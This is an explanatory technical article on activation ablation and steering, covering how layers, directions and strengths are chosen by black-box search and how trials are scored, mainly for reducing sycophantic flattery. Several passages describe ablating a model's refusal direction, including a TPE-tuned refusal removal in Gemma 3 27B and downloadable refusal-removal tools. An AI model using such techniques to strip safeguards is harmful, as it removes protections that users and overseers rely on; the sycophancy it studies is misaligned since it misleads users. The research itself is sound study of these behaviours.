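# Choosing the layer, direction and strength of activation ablation by black-box optimisation

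## What is activation ablation, and what has to be chosen?

Activation ablation is a way to weaken one behaviour of a language model without retraining the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step. Ablation subtracts the part of those numbers that varies with the behaviour and leaves the rest unchanged. Much of the research concerns refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline some requests, but ablation also applies to milder traits. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), for example, tests whether it can move a model away from a given conversational tone or style of debate.

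The edit is one line of arithmetic. The hard part is choosing where in the model to apply it, what to subtract, and how much. An optimiser often makes these choices by trial and error, using only the score of each attempt.

### Layers and the residual stream

Flattery is one example of a behaviour to weaken. A model opens its answers by calling the user's question brilliant, and someone wants it to stop.

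The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers; a large model may have 80 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

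This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is, at any point, the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector in the stream at a particular layer and token.

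Two properties of the residual stream matter for ablation. First, whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer subtracts it, so a single edit halfway up the stack changes the input of every layer above. Second, the individual coordinates have no special role. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no reason to expect a behaviour such as flattery to correspond to a single coordinate. Researchers look instead for a direction, a unit vector r along which the behaviour varies. The component of an activation h along r is the dot product h·r, which is found by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. This single number measures how far h extends in that direction.

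### Finding a direction

Researchers usually estimate r by difference in means. They collect replies that flatter the user and neutral replies to the same questions, run the model over both sets, and record the activation at a chosen layer and token. They then average the activations in each set and subtract the neutral average from the flattering one.

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. The flattering replies average (2, 2.25) and the neutral ones (0.5, 0.25). The difference, (1.5, 2), has length 2.5, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8). The flattering average has a component of 3 along r, and the neutral average has a component of 0.5.

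Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, did this for real flattery. They took arithmetic problems and simple factual questions and added praise of the user to some of the replies. They varied the wording so that the direction would not just track a few adjectives, and included decoys such as "perfectly adequate", which is phrased like praise but isn't warm. In the model Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the resulting direction separated flattering replies from the others by layer 8. It was also nearly at right angles to the directions for agreeing with the user when the user is right and when the user is wrong. Adding it to the stream raised the rate of praise but barely changed the rate of agreement.

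That result is clean in large part because the data were clean. A difference in means picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets, wanted or not. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compared agreeing with disagreeing replies, and steering with the resulting direction reduced agreement with true statements as well as with the user's mistakes. The model's activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied distinct regions, but both projected equally onto the direction. Changing the strength can't separate two behaviours that the direction mixes, which is one reason to choose the direction too rather than take it as given.

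### Removing the component

With a unit vector r in hand, directional ablation replaces each activation h by

h' = h − w(h·r)r

where w is the strength. The formula measures the component of h along r, and then subtracts the fraction w of it. What remains along r is (1 − w)(h·r), and everything at right angles to r stays as it was.

Take h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The component is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

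| Strength w | Edited activation h' | Component left along r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |

Setting w = 1 removes the component. Values above 1 reverse its sign, so an activation that pointed towards flattery now points away from it.

Removing more of a behaviour's internal representation does not always reduce the behaviour further, so full removal (w = 1) is not always the best choice. *Flattery in Motion* (2025) tested partial removal on sycophancy in models that answer questions about video. A strength of 0.25 worked best, bringing sycophancy close to zero in most categories, and 0.5 still did well. At 1 the edit lost most of its effect, leaving sycophancy almost as high as before. The paper's explanation is that heavy removal distorts the model's internal space beyond the correction it needs, but this is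 a guess. The edit also removed a subspace spanned by several directions, which is a blunter operation than removing one.

There is also a question about what "removed" should mean. Setting the component to 0 sounds neutral, but in the example above the neutral replies had an average component of 0.5. An activation with a component of 0 is therefore unusual in its own way. The alternative is to replace the component with an average value m:

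h' = h − (h·r − m)r

With m = 0.5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (1.1, −0.2). Its component along the direction is now 0.5, the average for neutral replies. This changes the activation less than removing the component entirely, and can do less damage to other outputs.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the substitute value matters, though for whole components of a small model (attention heads and MLPs) rather than for directions. They distinguish deletion, the loss of the component's information, from spoofing, where the substitute value gives later layers misleading information. They then searched for the constant that did the least harm. For the median component, that constant caused 11% of the harm that zero caused and 33% of the harm that the mean caused, so most of the harm measured with zeros or means came from the substitute value.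 The choice of value does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed sets of components, repeated the experiments with means, and reached the same findings.

### Ablation and steering

Activation steering is closely related to ablation. It adds a fixed vector to the stream, giving h' = h + a·r, where a is negative to suppress the behaviour. Unlike ablation, it adds the same vector whatever the activation already contains.

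In the example, steering against flattery by the full difference between the two averages subtracts 2.5r from every activation. This changes the component of (2, 1) along r from 2 to −0.5. It also changes the component of the average neutral activation from 0.5 to −2, although that activation needed no correction. Ablation at w = 1 would move the average neutral activation by only 0.5 and would not move an activation with no component along r.

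Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, compared the two edits on sycophantic answering in three models that send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. They measured how far a user's stated opinion shifted the model's preference towards the matching answer, then tried to remove that shift. Instructing the models to be objective instead made the shift 8% to 29% larger. Both edits used the same directions in the same candidate parts of the model, but one subtracted a fixed amount and the other subtracted a multiple of the component, as in the ablation formula. The last three columns give the edited model's score as a percentage of its original score on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

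| Model | Edit | Shift removed | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Fixed | 42% | 72% | 92% | 101% |
| OLMoE | Proportional | 77% | 100% | 86% | 102% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Fixed | 31% | 65% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Proportional | 87% | 92% | 85% | 86% |
| Granite | Fixed | 38% | 75% | 99% | 93% |
| Granite | Proportional | 60% | 103% | 80% | 66% |

Hassani and colleagues favour the proportional edit. The evidence for it is strong on the behaviour itself and on mathematics, but weaker elsewhere. General-knowledge scores fell further under the proportional edit in all three models, and Granite lost a third of its TruthfulQA score. Part of that loss may come from removing so much more of the shift. The edits also acted only at the token where the model picks a multiple-choice answer, so the comparison does not cover free writing.

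Some methods combine the two. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, edit an activation only if it falls on the wrong side of a boundary. One version moves the component to a set target value. Another reflects it across the boundary, which is the ablation formula with w = 2 when the boundary is at 0. In their tests on honesty and compassion, both preserved general ability better than adding a fixed vector did.

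### The same edit in the weights

So far the edit happens while the model runs. It can also go into the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. Each part of a layer ends with a matrix W, which turns the part's internal result a into the vector Wa that it adds to the stream. Instead of subtracting the unwanted component from Wa every time, one can subtract it from the matrix once:

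W' = W − w·r(rᵀW)

For any a, W'a then equals Wa − w(r·Wa)r, which is the ablation formula applied to the layer's output. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a full-strength projection of this kind to erase a model's knowledge of a concept, but with a set of directions for each layer instead of a single direction.

If every matrix that adds to the stream gets this edit at w = 1, including the table that supplies the initial token vectors, then nothing along r ever enters the stream, and the result is the same as removing it at every step. In other cases the two edits give different results. Suppose the initial vector has a component of 4 along r and the next two layers add nothing along r. Ablating the stream after each of those layers at w = 0.5 reduces the component to 2 and then to 1, while the weight edit halves it only once, in the initial vector, and leaves it at 2. The difference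 is even larger when only one layer is edited. Ablating the stream at layer 10 removes what layers 1 to 9 added along r, but editing layer 10's matrices affects only what layer 10 itself adds. The same layer and strength therefore have different effects in the two versions, and the best choice for one may not suit the other.

Normalisation causes a further problem. Transformers rescale their vectors at various points to keep the numbers in a workable range. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced a common method, which divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate) and then multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, learned in training. Many models normalise only the input of each layer part. The output goes into the stream without being rescaled, so the algebra behind the weight edit still holds.

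Other models also normalise the output of the matrix W before adding it to the stream. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 as models that normalise both input and output. *LayerRoPE* (2026) classes OLMo 2 among those that normalise only the output, and the equations in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the model's technical report, agree with that. The disagreement makes no difference here, because both arrangements place a normalisation between the edited matrix and the stream.

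Suppose the edited weights W' produce (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r = (0.6, 0.8), and the gains are 1 and 2. Multiplying by the gains gives (0.8, −1.2), whose component along r is −0.48. Dividing by the root mean square of the original vector makes that component about −0.68. The gains scale the two coordinates by different amounts, which changes the vector's direction and gives it a component along r again.

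Partial strengths fail for a simpler reason. If a layer's output points entirely along r, halving it changes only its length, which normalisation restores, so the edit has no effect. If the output points only partly along r, normalisation enlarges everything that remains and so undoes some of the reduction. How much all this matters in practice depends on the learned gains. *LayerRoPE* found that the gains on MLP outputs grow almost steadily with depth in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, so the same weight edit probably leaves a different residue at different layers. Editing the residual stream itself, after the layer's output is added, avoids the problem.

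### Why the choice comes down to trial and error

The practice of choosing by score goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Difference in means gives a separate vector for every layer and token position where activations are recorded, and the averages alone don't determine which one to use. So they scored all the vectors on a separate set of validation prompts and kept the best. Their search varied only the vector. Once the strength and the set of edited layers vary as well, there are too many combinations to try them all.

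A configuration is one complete choice of layers, directions and strengths, and a trial applies one configuration to the model and scores the result. Scoring is awkward because flattery is a property of the finished reply, so the model has to write the reply, token by token, before it can be judged. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a second language model gives each reply a sycophancy score from 0 to 100, which counts both effusive flattery and unconditional agreement, and a separate score for coherence. Many searches also record how far the edited model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, usually as a KL divergence.

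A small change in w may leave the reply unchanged, or it may alter an early word and so change the rest of the reply. Ordinary calculus therefore can't supply a smooth slope from the judge's score back to w. This makes the problem a black-box one, in which the optimiser can only submit configurations and receive their scores.

Testing every combination of layer and strength takes many replies. Herbster and colleagues swept all 80 layers of a Llama model, using five strengths for their simplest edit, the fixed vector, and 112 prompts for their honesty test. A full grid of that size means 44,800 replies for one edit and one behaviour, and the judge has to score each reply once for honesty and once for coherence. The sweep has to be repeated for each new model because the best layers differ between architectures. In their results, the middle layers responded best for both behaviours, so a search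 can concentrate there, and the differences between layers were large enough to detect with a small set of prompts.

One mostly can't settle the choices separately, first the layer and then the strength. In the same experiments, adding the compassion vector beyond layer 30 made the text incoherent, but only at high strengths. The choice of tokens to edit also mattered. With layer and strength held fixed, adding the honesty vector at every token, including the prompt, gave an honesty score of 75, against 38 when the edit covered only the reply. (The unedited model, under an instruction to deceive, scored 24.) *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), which also studied steering, found layers where none of the strengths tested left the text fluent enough to pass its filter, including eight such layers for one behaviour in a Llama model.

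A good direction may not work at every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues could tell flattering replies from the rest at layer 8, but steering began to change the model's behaviour only around layer 20. A layer that looks useless at one strength may also be the best one at another, so a search that picks a layer at a fixed strength and then tunes the strength can miss the best pair. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) searched the strength and the arrangement of layers together on half of its test scenarios and kept the other half for the final evaluation.

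## How are layers, directions and strengths turned into a search problem?

An optimiser needs each configuration as a list of numbers. Before the search begins, someone has to choose what each number represents and which values it can take. These choices define the search space, which is the set of all configurations the optimiser can return.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, had to choose layers, directions and strengths for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers and a 5,376-dimensional residual stream. Searching for a direction coordinate by coordinate would mean setting 5,376 numbers per layer, far too many for trial and error. Researchers therefore compute a direction for every layer beforehand, usually by difference in means, and then search over which of these directions to use, where to apply them, and how strongly.

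### One or two numbers

The simplest way to describe a candidate is by its layer and strength, with the layer determining the direction. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) searched this way when adding vectors to give a model a chosen trait. It tried whole-number strengths at two layers, kept the combination that made the model express the trait most while coherence stayed above a minimum, and then tried finer steps around that strength. The search tested at most about 20 configurations, but both layers came from earlier work, so it could not have found a better layer elsewhere.

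An edit at one layer also does not remove any flattery that later layers add. An alternative is to remove a single direction at all 62 layers, which again requires choosing two numbers: the layer that supplies the direction, and the strength. Arditi and colleagues searched for a single refusal vector this way, always removing it fully. This approach assumes that the behaviour lies along the same direction at every layer.

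Giving each layer its own direction avoids the assumption that one direction works for every layer. If all the layers share one strength, that strength is the only number left to tune. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) used this setup for its fixed-strength steering. It edited every layer because later layers can compensate for a change made in earlier ones.

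A strength that has little effect at one layer can have a large effect when applied at many, so shared and single-layer strengths are not comparable. For example, ablating the same direction ten times in succession at w = 0.1 leaves only 35% of the original component (0.9¹⁰). For steering, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the length of activations varies so much with depth that the same added amount can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. The paper sets the amount as a fraction of the activation's length, whereas w in ablation is already a fraction.

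A search over a single shared strength can also depend on an earlier choice of how to divide that strength among the layers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* steered three models against sycophancy at all layers at once and compared three rules for dividing one overall strength. The uniform rule gave every layer the same amount relative to the scale of its activations. The effect-size rule gave more to layers where the direction separated the two kinds of reply well. The raw rule left the vectors at their natural lengths, so late layers dominated. The table gives the change in the judge's sycophancy score at the strongest setting, with the coherence score in brackets. Unedited models scored about 92 for coherence.

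| Edit | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | −6.2 (91.8) | −7.2 (93.0) | −7.7 (90.5) |
| All layers, uniform | −14.5 (76.2) | −14.7 (86.5) | −8.5 (86.8) |
| All layers, effect size | −15.5 (29.2) | −13.0 (77.2) | −7.5 (78.2) |
| All layers, raw | −14.5 (1.0) | −27.2 (0.0) | −21.5 (0.0) |

Under the raw rule, the models repeated a single token. The test used only 20 prompts, so the small differences between rows mean little, but this collapse is clear. An optimiser tuning the overall strength of the raw rule could have weakened its effect but could not have turned it into the uniform rule.

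### Letting the strength vary with depth

A smooth curve lets the strength vary without adding many numbers. One option is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which gives layer ℓ the strength

w_ℓ = A·exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the centre, σ the width and A the height. With μ = 30, σ = 5 and A = 1, layer 30 gets a strength of 1, layer 35 gets 0.61, layer 40 gets 0.14 and layer 45 gets 0.01.

In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) used this Gaussian curve to add honesty directions. They tested whether seven models would report what they believed when a prompt pressed them to say something false. The Gaussian beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of the seven. In Qwen 2.5 7B, single-layer steering lowered honesty from 27.0 to 24.4, while the Gaussian raised it to 33.9. In the two models where they held the total amount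 of steering fixed, the Gaussian also did better than spreading the steering evenly, concentrating it in a band of layers or scattering it at random.

The exception was Mistral 7B, which reached 18.9 with no steering, 32.9 with the Gaussian and 40.7 with single-layer steering. This may be partly because the Gaussian's height is always 1 in the formula as Góral and colleagues write it, whereas in their single-layer search the strength was also tuned, and came out at 2 for one of the Llama models. A very narrow Gaussian is almost a single-layer edit, so if its height had been tuned too, it could have come close to any single-layer configuration.

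A Gaussian can't have two peaks or a sharp edge. Dividing the layers into blocks, each with its own strength, allows both, but all layers in a block must share a value. The most flexible version gives each layer its own strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, point out that the computation needed to find the best combination then grows exponentially with the number of layers, which is why steering methods usually use one strength for all layers. Their method computes the strength from each activation, which would take 62 × 5,377 = 333,374 parameters for Gemma 3 27B. It learns its parameters with gradients instead of trial and error.

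The next table gives the number of choices for a 62-layer model, allowing five values for each strength, height and width. Each edited layer uses its own direction, except where all layers share one.

| Description | Numbers | Combinations | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strength shared by all layers | 1 | 5 | Stronger edits at some layers than at others |
| One layer, one strength | 2 | 310 | Editing several layers |
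| One direction at all layers | 2 | 310 | A direction that changes with depth |
| Gaussian | 3 | 1,550 | Two peaks, sharp edges |
| 14 blocks | 14 | 6.1 billion | Differences within a block |
| A strength for each layer | 62 | 2 × 10⁴³ | Directions borrowed from other layers |

### Directions between layers

A source layer is a whole number, so the search can use the direction from layer 20 or layer 21 but nothing in between. Interpolation allows fractional positions, so 20.4 means 60% of layer 20's direction plus 40% of layer 21's, rescaled to length 1. If the flattery directions at the two layers are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), position 20.5 gives (0.7, 0.7), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling. The optimiser can then adjust the direction in small steps, as it does the strength, and may find a mixture that works better than either original direction.

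Interpolating between neighbouring layers' directions only makes sense if those directions are similar. If they were opposite, the halfway point would be zero and there would be nothing to rescale. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, measured the similarity of directions linked to personality traits in two 8-billion-parameter models. They used the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Among the middle layers, where steering worked best, the average cosine between two layers' directions was 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. They call these directions nearly collinear, which overstates the similarity because the angle is about 50 degrees, but unrelated directions in a space this large would usually have a cosine near 0. The average covers all pairs of middle layers, so directions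 from adjacent layers are probably more similar. Even at 0.65, the halfway direction has a cosine of 0.91 with each of its two sources.

An optimiser can do considerably better when it has information about which options are similar. Abe, Wang and Watanabe (2025), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator Can Solve Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization More Efficiently*, studied TPE, an optimiser that favours values common among good trials and rare among bad ones. Standard TPE treats all options in an unordered list as equally similar. On three of four artificial problems with hundreds or thousands of options, it did no better than random search over 100 trials. A version given the distances between options found better solutions on all four. Layers have a natural order, so interpolating between them provides a distance without extra work.

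### Choosing a subset

The best layers to edit may not be consecutive. If each of 62 layers can be edited or left unchanged, there are 2⁶², or about 4.6 quintillion, possible sets. The same is true of any 62 candidate directions, whether they come from different layers, token positions or sets of example replies. Choosing among these sets is a combinatorial problem, in which the value of adding one direction depends on which others are already included.

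Many researchers avoid a large search by choosing from a short list of layer options. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares seven options per model: three single layers, three ranges of consecutive layers, and all layers. *AmbiSteer* (2026) limits the choice to one layer or five consecutive layers, and fixes the layers before tuning the strength.

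Nelwan and Wicaksono tested how much a full search improves on scoring layers individually. They steered models towards yes-or-no answers that fit a personality trait, and scored all 4,960 sets of three layers out of 32. With 200 prompts, this took 992,000 runs for each test case, compared with 6,400 for scoring the 32 layers one at a time. A 62-layer model has 37,820 such sets, which would need about 7.6 million runs. When they chose layers separately for each prompt, taking the three with the best individual effects came within about 2.6 percentage points of the full search in every case, and usually within one. The middle layers' directions are similar, so one can often replace another.

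The shortcut was less reliable when one set of layers had to serve every prompt, picking the best triple in only 10 of 24 cases. For 4 of the 12 pairs of model and trait, steering the three individually best layers made the intended answer less likely than it was without steering. Each of the three layers received its full strength. An optimiser choosing the layers and the strength together could have lowered that strength.

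### When the best configuration lies outside the search space

Suppose a model has an early, a middle and a late block of layers, and its flattery starts at 10 points. Fully ablating either the early or the late block removes 4 points. Ablating the middle block removes only 1 point and does 6 points of damage to other answers. Strengths between 0 and 1 have proportional effects, and the score to minimise is the remaining flattery plus the damage.

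| Description | Best strengths (early, middle, late) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One shared strength | 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
| A single hump | 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| One strength per block | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |

A search over the shared strength will never score below 7, however many trials it runs. The hump fails because it can't edit both the early and late layers without also editing the middle ones. Blocks also fail if their boundaries are in the wrong place. With two blocks, one covering the early and middle layers and the other the late layers, the best score is 6. The trial scores would not reveal the problem, because the search would still settle on its best available value and appear finished.

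*Sub-linear Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimisation in Unknown Search Spaces* (2020) points out that an arbitrary finite search space may miss the optimum however large it is, and that optimisation becomes less efficient as the space grows. Both this paper and *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Search Space* (2019) start with a limited region and expand it during the search. This helps when the best strength lies outside the allowed range, but not when the search space has no parameter for what needs to change, as with the shared strength above.

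### Fourteen strengths for 62 layers

Macar and colleagues studied whether a model can notice a change to its own activations. They added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial hides some of what it can detect. To test this, they ablated refusal and asked again.

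They computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of the 62 layers, then grouped the layers into 14 consecutive regions and gave each region one strength. TPE tuned the 14 strengths over 500 trials, starting from a configuration that already produced coherent text. In each trial, a judge model scored replies to a small set of prompts for the target behaviour and for coherence. Public tools have since automated this kind of search for removing refusals, and WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported that tools for making models with refusals removed are available to download.

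After the edit, the model detected 63.8% of injected concepts, up from 10.8%. It both detected and correctly named 24.1%, up from 4.6%. False positives, where the model reported an injection that had not happened, rose from 0% to 7.3%. The optimiser did not use the detection scores, so the improvement can't have come from tuning to that test.

The comparison somewhat favours the edited model. Macar and colleagues compared the two versions at an injection strength of 2, because the edited model's text lost coherence at higher strengths. The unedited model did best at a strength of 4, where it detected about 38% of concepts with no false positives. The edited model's 63.8% is still well above that, but the gap is much smaller than when both models are tested at 2.

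A wider test on five models, including Gemma again, used a much simpler description, with each layer's own direction and one strength for the whole model. The strength was chosen without a TPE search, as the smallest candidate, out of a few, that weakened refusal by a set amount. At the models' best settings, detection, measured as true detections minus false positives, improved in all five, with gains ranging from 14.6 points for OLMo 3.1 32B to 58.2 points for Gemma. Ablating a random direction mostly gave no improvement.

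By the same measure, the 14-strength edit had improved Gemma by 45.7 points, so one strength seems to have worked about as well as 14 on detection. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the wider test estimated detection from the model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" instead of judging full replies. Macar and colleagues also didn't report whether the 14 strengths preserved coherence better, which might have justified the longer search.

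## How is a trial scored?

Every trial needs one score for how much of the behaviour remains and another for how far the model's other outputs have moved. The first score is not enough on its own, because a broken model can also stop showing the behaviour. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the largest falls in sycophancy came from the models that had collapsed, and an optimiser using only the first score would have picked them.

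### How much of the behaviour remains

A keyword count takes almost no compute, less than any other measure. The score is the share of replies that contain at least one phrase from a hand-written list of telltale phrases, such as "great question" and "brilliant". The same replies always get the same score. But the count misses praise that isn't on the list, such as "few people would think to ask that", and it wrongly includes a chemistry answer about the dye brilliant green.

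A classifier, a model trained to sort text into fixed categories, can detect flattery that uses none of the listed phrases. A model judge does a similar job by following written instructions, without special training. Both take more compute than a keyword count because a second model has to process every reply.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) compared a judge with a phrase list on 28,400 replies to harmless requests, many of which the models had refused anyway. The two agreed on 85.2% of the replies, where chance alone would give about 51%. Cohen's kappa (κ), which rescales agreement so that 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.70. The judge marked 46.3% of the replies as refusals and the list marked 34.4%. The judge alone therefore marked about 13% of the replies, and the list alone marked 1% to 2%. The judge's instructions also counted deflecting and moralising as refusals, which a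 list of explicit refusals would mostly miss.

A judge is only useful if its ratings resemble people's. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, checked this for flattery. Participants in their experiment discussed decisions with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. A judge rated each conversation from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering), and rated how much the chatbot agreed with the user. Research assistants rated 160 of the same conversations.

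| Average rating | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, ordinary chatbot | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Increase with the sycophantic chatbot | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Agreement, ordinary chatbot | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Increase with the sycophantic chatbot | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The judge rated flattery almost a point higher than people did, but it found about the same difference between the two chatbots. A search compares configurations with one another, so a constant offset does not affect their ranking. For ratings of agreement, the judge found a difference only about 60% as large as people did, perhaps because its ratings were already near the top of the scale. That would make a real improvement harder to detect. People's ratings were not very consistent either. Two people's flattery ratings of the same conversation correlated at only 0.22, compared with 0.45 between a person's rating and the judge's.

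Sycophancy is hard to score partly because it covers several things. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) had 877 people rate chatbot conversations and found three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People disliked obsequiousness, which includes excessive flattery, but liked excitement, which covers enthusiasm about the conversation. A judge that scores sycophancy as a whole could therefore favour a configuration that makes the model cold but leaves the flattery in place. Whoever sets up the search has to decide beforehand which component to remove.

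Judges can make the same kind of mistake as keyword lists. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of social sycophancy, reports that its judge sometimes classed advice as emotionally validating just because it contained the words "be empathetic". Overall, judges agree with people fairly well. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) collected three human labels for each of 300 replies to test a judge that decides whether replies side with the user. The judge matched the majority label 81.5% of the time (κ = 0.63), while the human labels matched one another 75.2% of the time.

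Those replies came from unedited models, and an edited model can produce text that a judge would rarely have to score otherwise. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) therefore asked people to label replies from models with and without interventions, without telling them which were which. These labels matched the judge's on 81.1% of replies when the choices were refusal, full response and non-response. The most common disagreement was between a full response and a non-response. If the judge mistakes a non-response for a full response, the search will favour configurations that break the model.

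Average scores vary less than single labels. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), the main steering method's gain was 15.25% with one company's judge and 15.42% with another's, although many of the individual verdicts differed. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as switching judges did. A trial that scores a few dozen replies benefits much less from averaging than a full study does.

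### How far other outputs have moved

The usual measure of movement is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. If the original model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the edited model gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The original probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the edited ones are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Token | Original p | Edited q | p ln(p / q) |
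|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.085 |

The KL divergence is about 0.085 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is 0 only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. It becomes very large if the edited model gives almost no probability to a token that was likely under the original. Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result to 0.092 nats.

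A search averages this number over a set of prompts. For an edit against flattery, these should be prompts that the original model answers without flattery. The edit should change the first word of a reply that used to begin with praise, so including such replies would penalise it for working. The average can be low even when the edit causes a large change on a few prompts. A KL of 6 on one prompt and 0 on 99 others gives the same average as a KL of 0.06 on all 100.

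KL rises slowly at first as an edit gets stronger. *CANS* (2026), which rescales individual neurons, averages the KL over general-purpose prompts and shows that both the KL and its slope are 0 at the unedited model. For small edits, the KL therefore grows with the square of the edit's size, so doubling a weak edit's strength roughly quadruples the KL. The same mathematics applies to w in ablation. Strong edits may not follow this pattern. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used much stronger interventions to push a model from one answer to another, and the KL rose almost linearly for 8 of the 10 pairs of answers it examined.

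Many searches compute the KL only for the first token of the reply. This takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to generate the reply, and the first token is sensitive to the intervention. *Steering Externalities* (2026) measured the KL token by token in two steered models and found that it was largest over the first few tokens and then settled quickly. But the first-token KL can miss errors later in a reply, which may run to hundreds of tokens. For example, a model can begin an arithmetic answer exactly as before and still get the sum wrong.

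Teacher-forced divergence covers the whole answer. The original model writes answers to a set of prompts, and the edited model assigns a probability to each token in those answers, given the tokens before it. The divergence is the average drop in log probability per token from the original model to the edited one. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the original model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the edited model gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25. The drops are 0, 0.29 and 0.69, so the divergence is 0.33 nats per token. First-token KL could be 0 here, because the first token has the same probability in both models.

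Measuring the probability of the original answer under the edited model takes relatively little compute, because a transformer can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. But this measure counts harmless rewording as damage. If the edited model is more likely to write "about" than "roughly", an original answer containing "roughly" becomes less probable, although the new wording is just as good. Herbster and colleagues also measured how probable the steered replies were under the unsteered model. This penalises rewording less, but repetitive text can pass because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

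A judge can instead rate the coherence of what the edited model writes. Coherence ratings detect collapse well but don't distinguish well between workable configurations. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) found that coherence stayed in a narrow, high range across all the workable ones. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which had two people check a judge's labels on 100 texts, treats fluency as a coarser signal than sentiment, topic or formality. Coherence ratings are also a poor measure of accuracy. Herbster and colleagues define coherence as fluency, structure and grammar, so a well-written wrong answer can get full marks.

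Capability tests measure accuracy on mathematics, general knowledge or programming questions with known answers. They come closest to what most people mean by damage. However, they are slow, because detecting a loss of a few points takes hundreds of questions, and they cover only the abilities they test. Raj (2026) found in *How Far Can You Steer?* that steering settings which passed three such tests could still harm other abilities. Searches therefore tend to use a faster measure for every trial and run capability tests only on the best-scoring setting.

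### Turning two scores into one choice

Suppose a search for a way to reduce flattery has tried four configurations. The last two columns show the fraction of flattery left plus the KL multiplied by a weight λ.

| Configuration | Flattery left | KL | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| B | 25% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| C | 30% | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.345 |
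| D | 5% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

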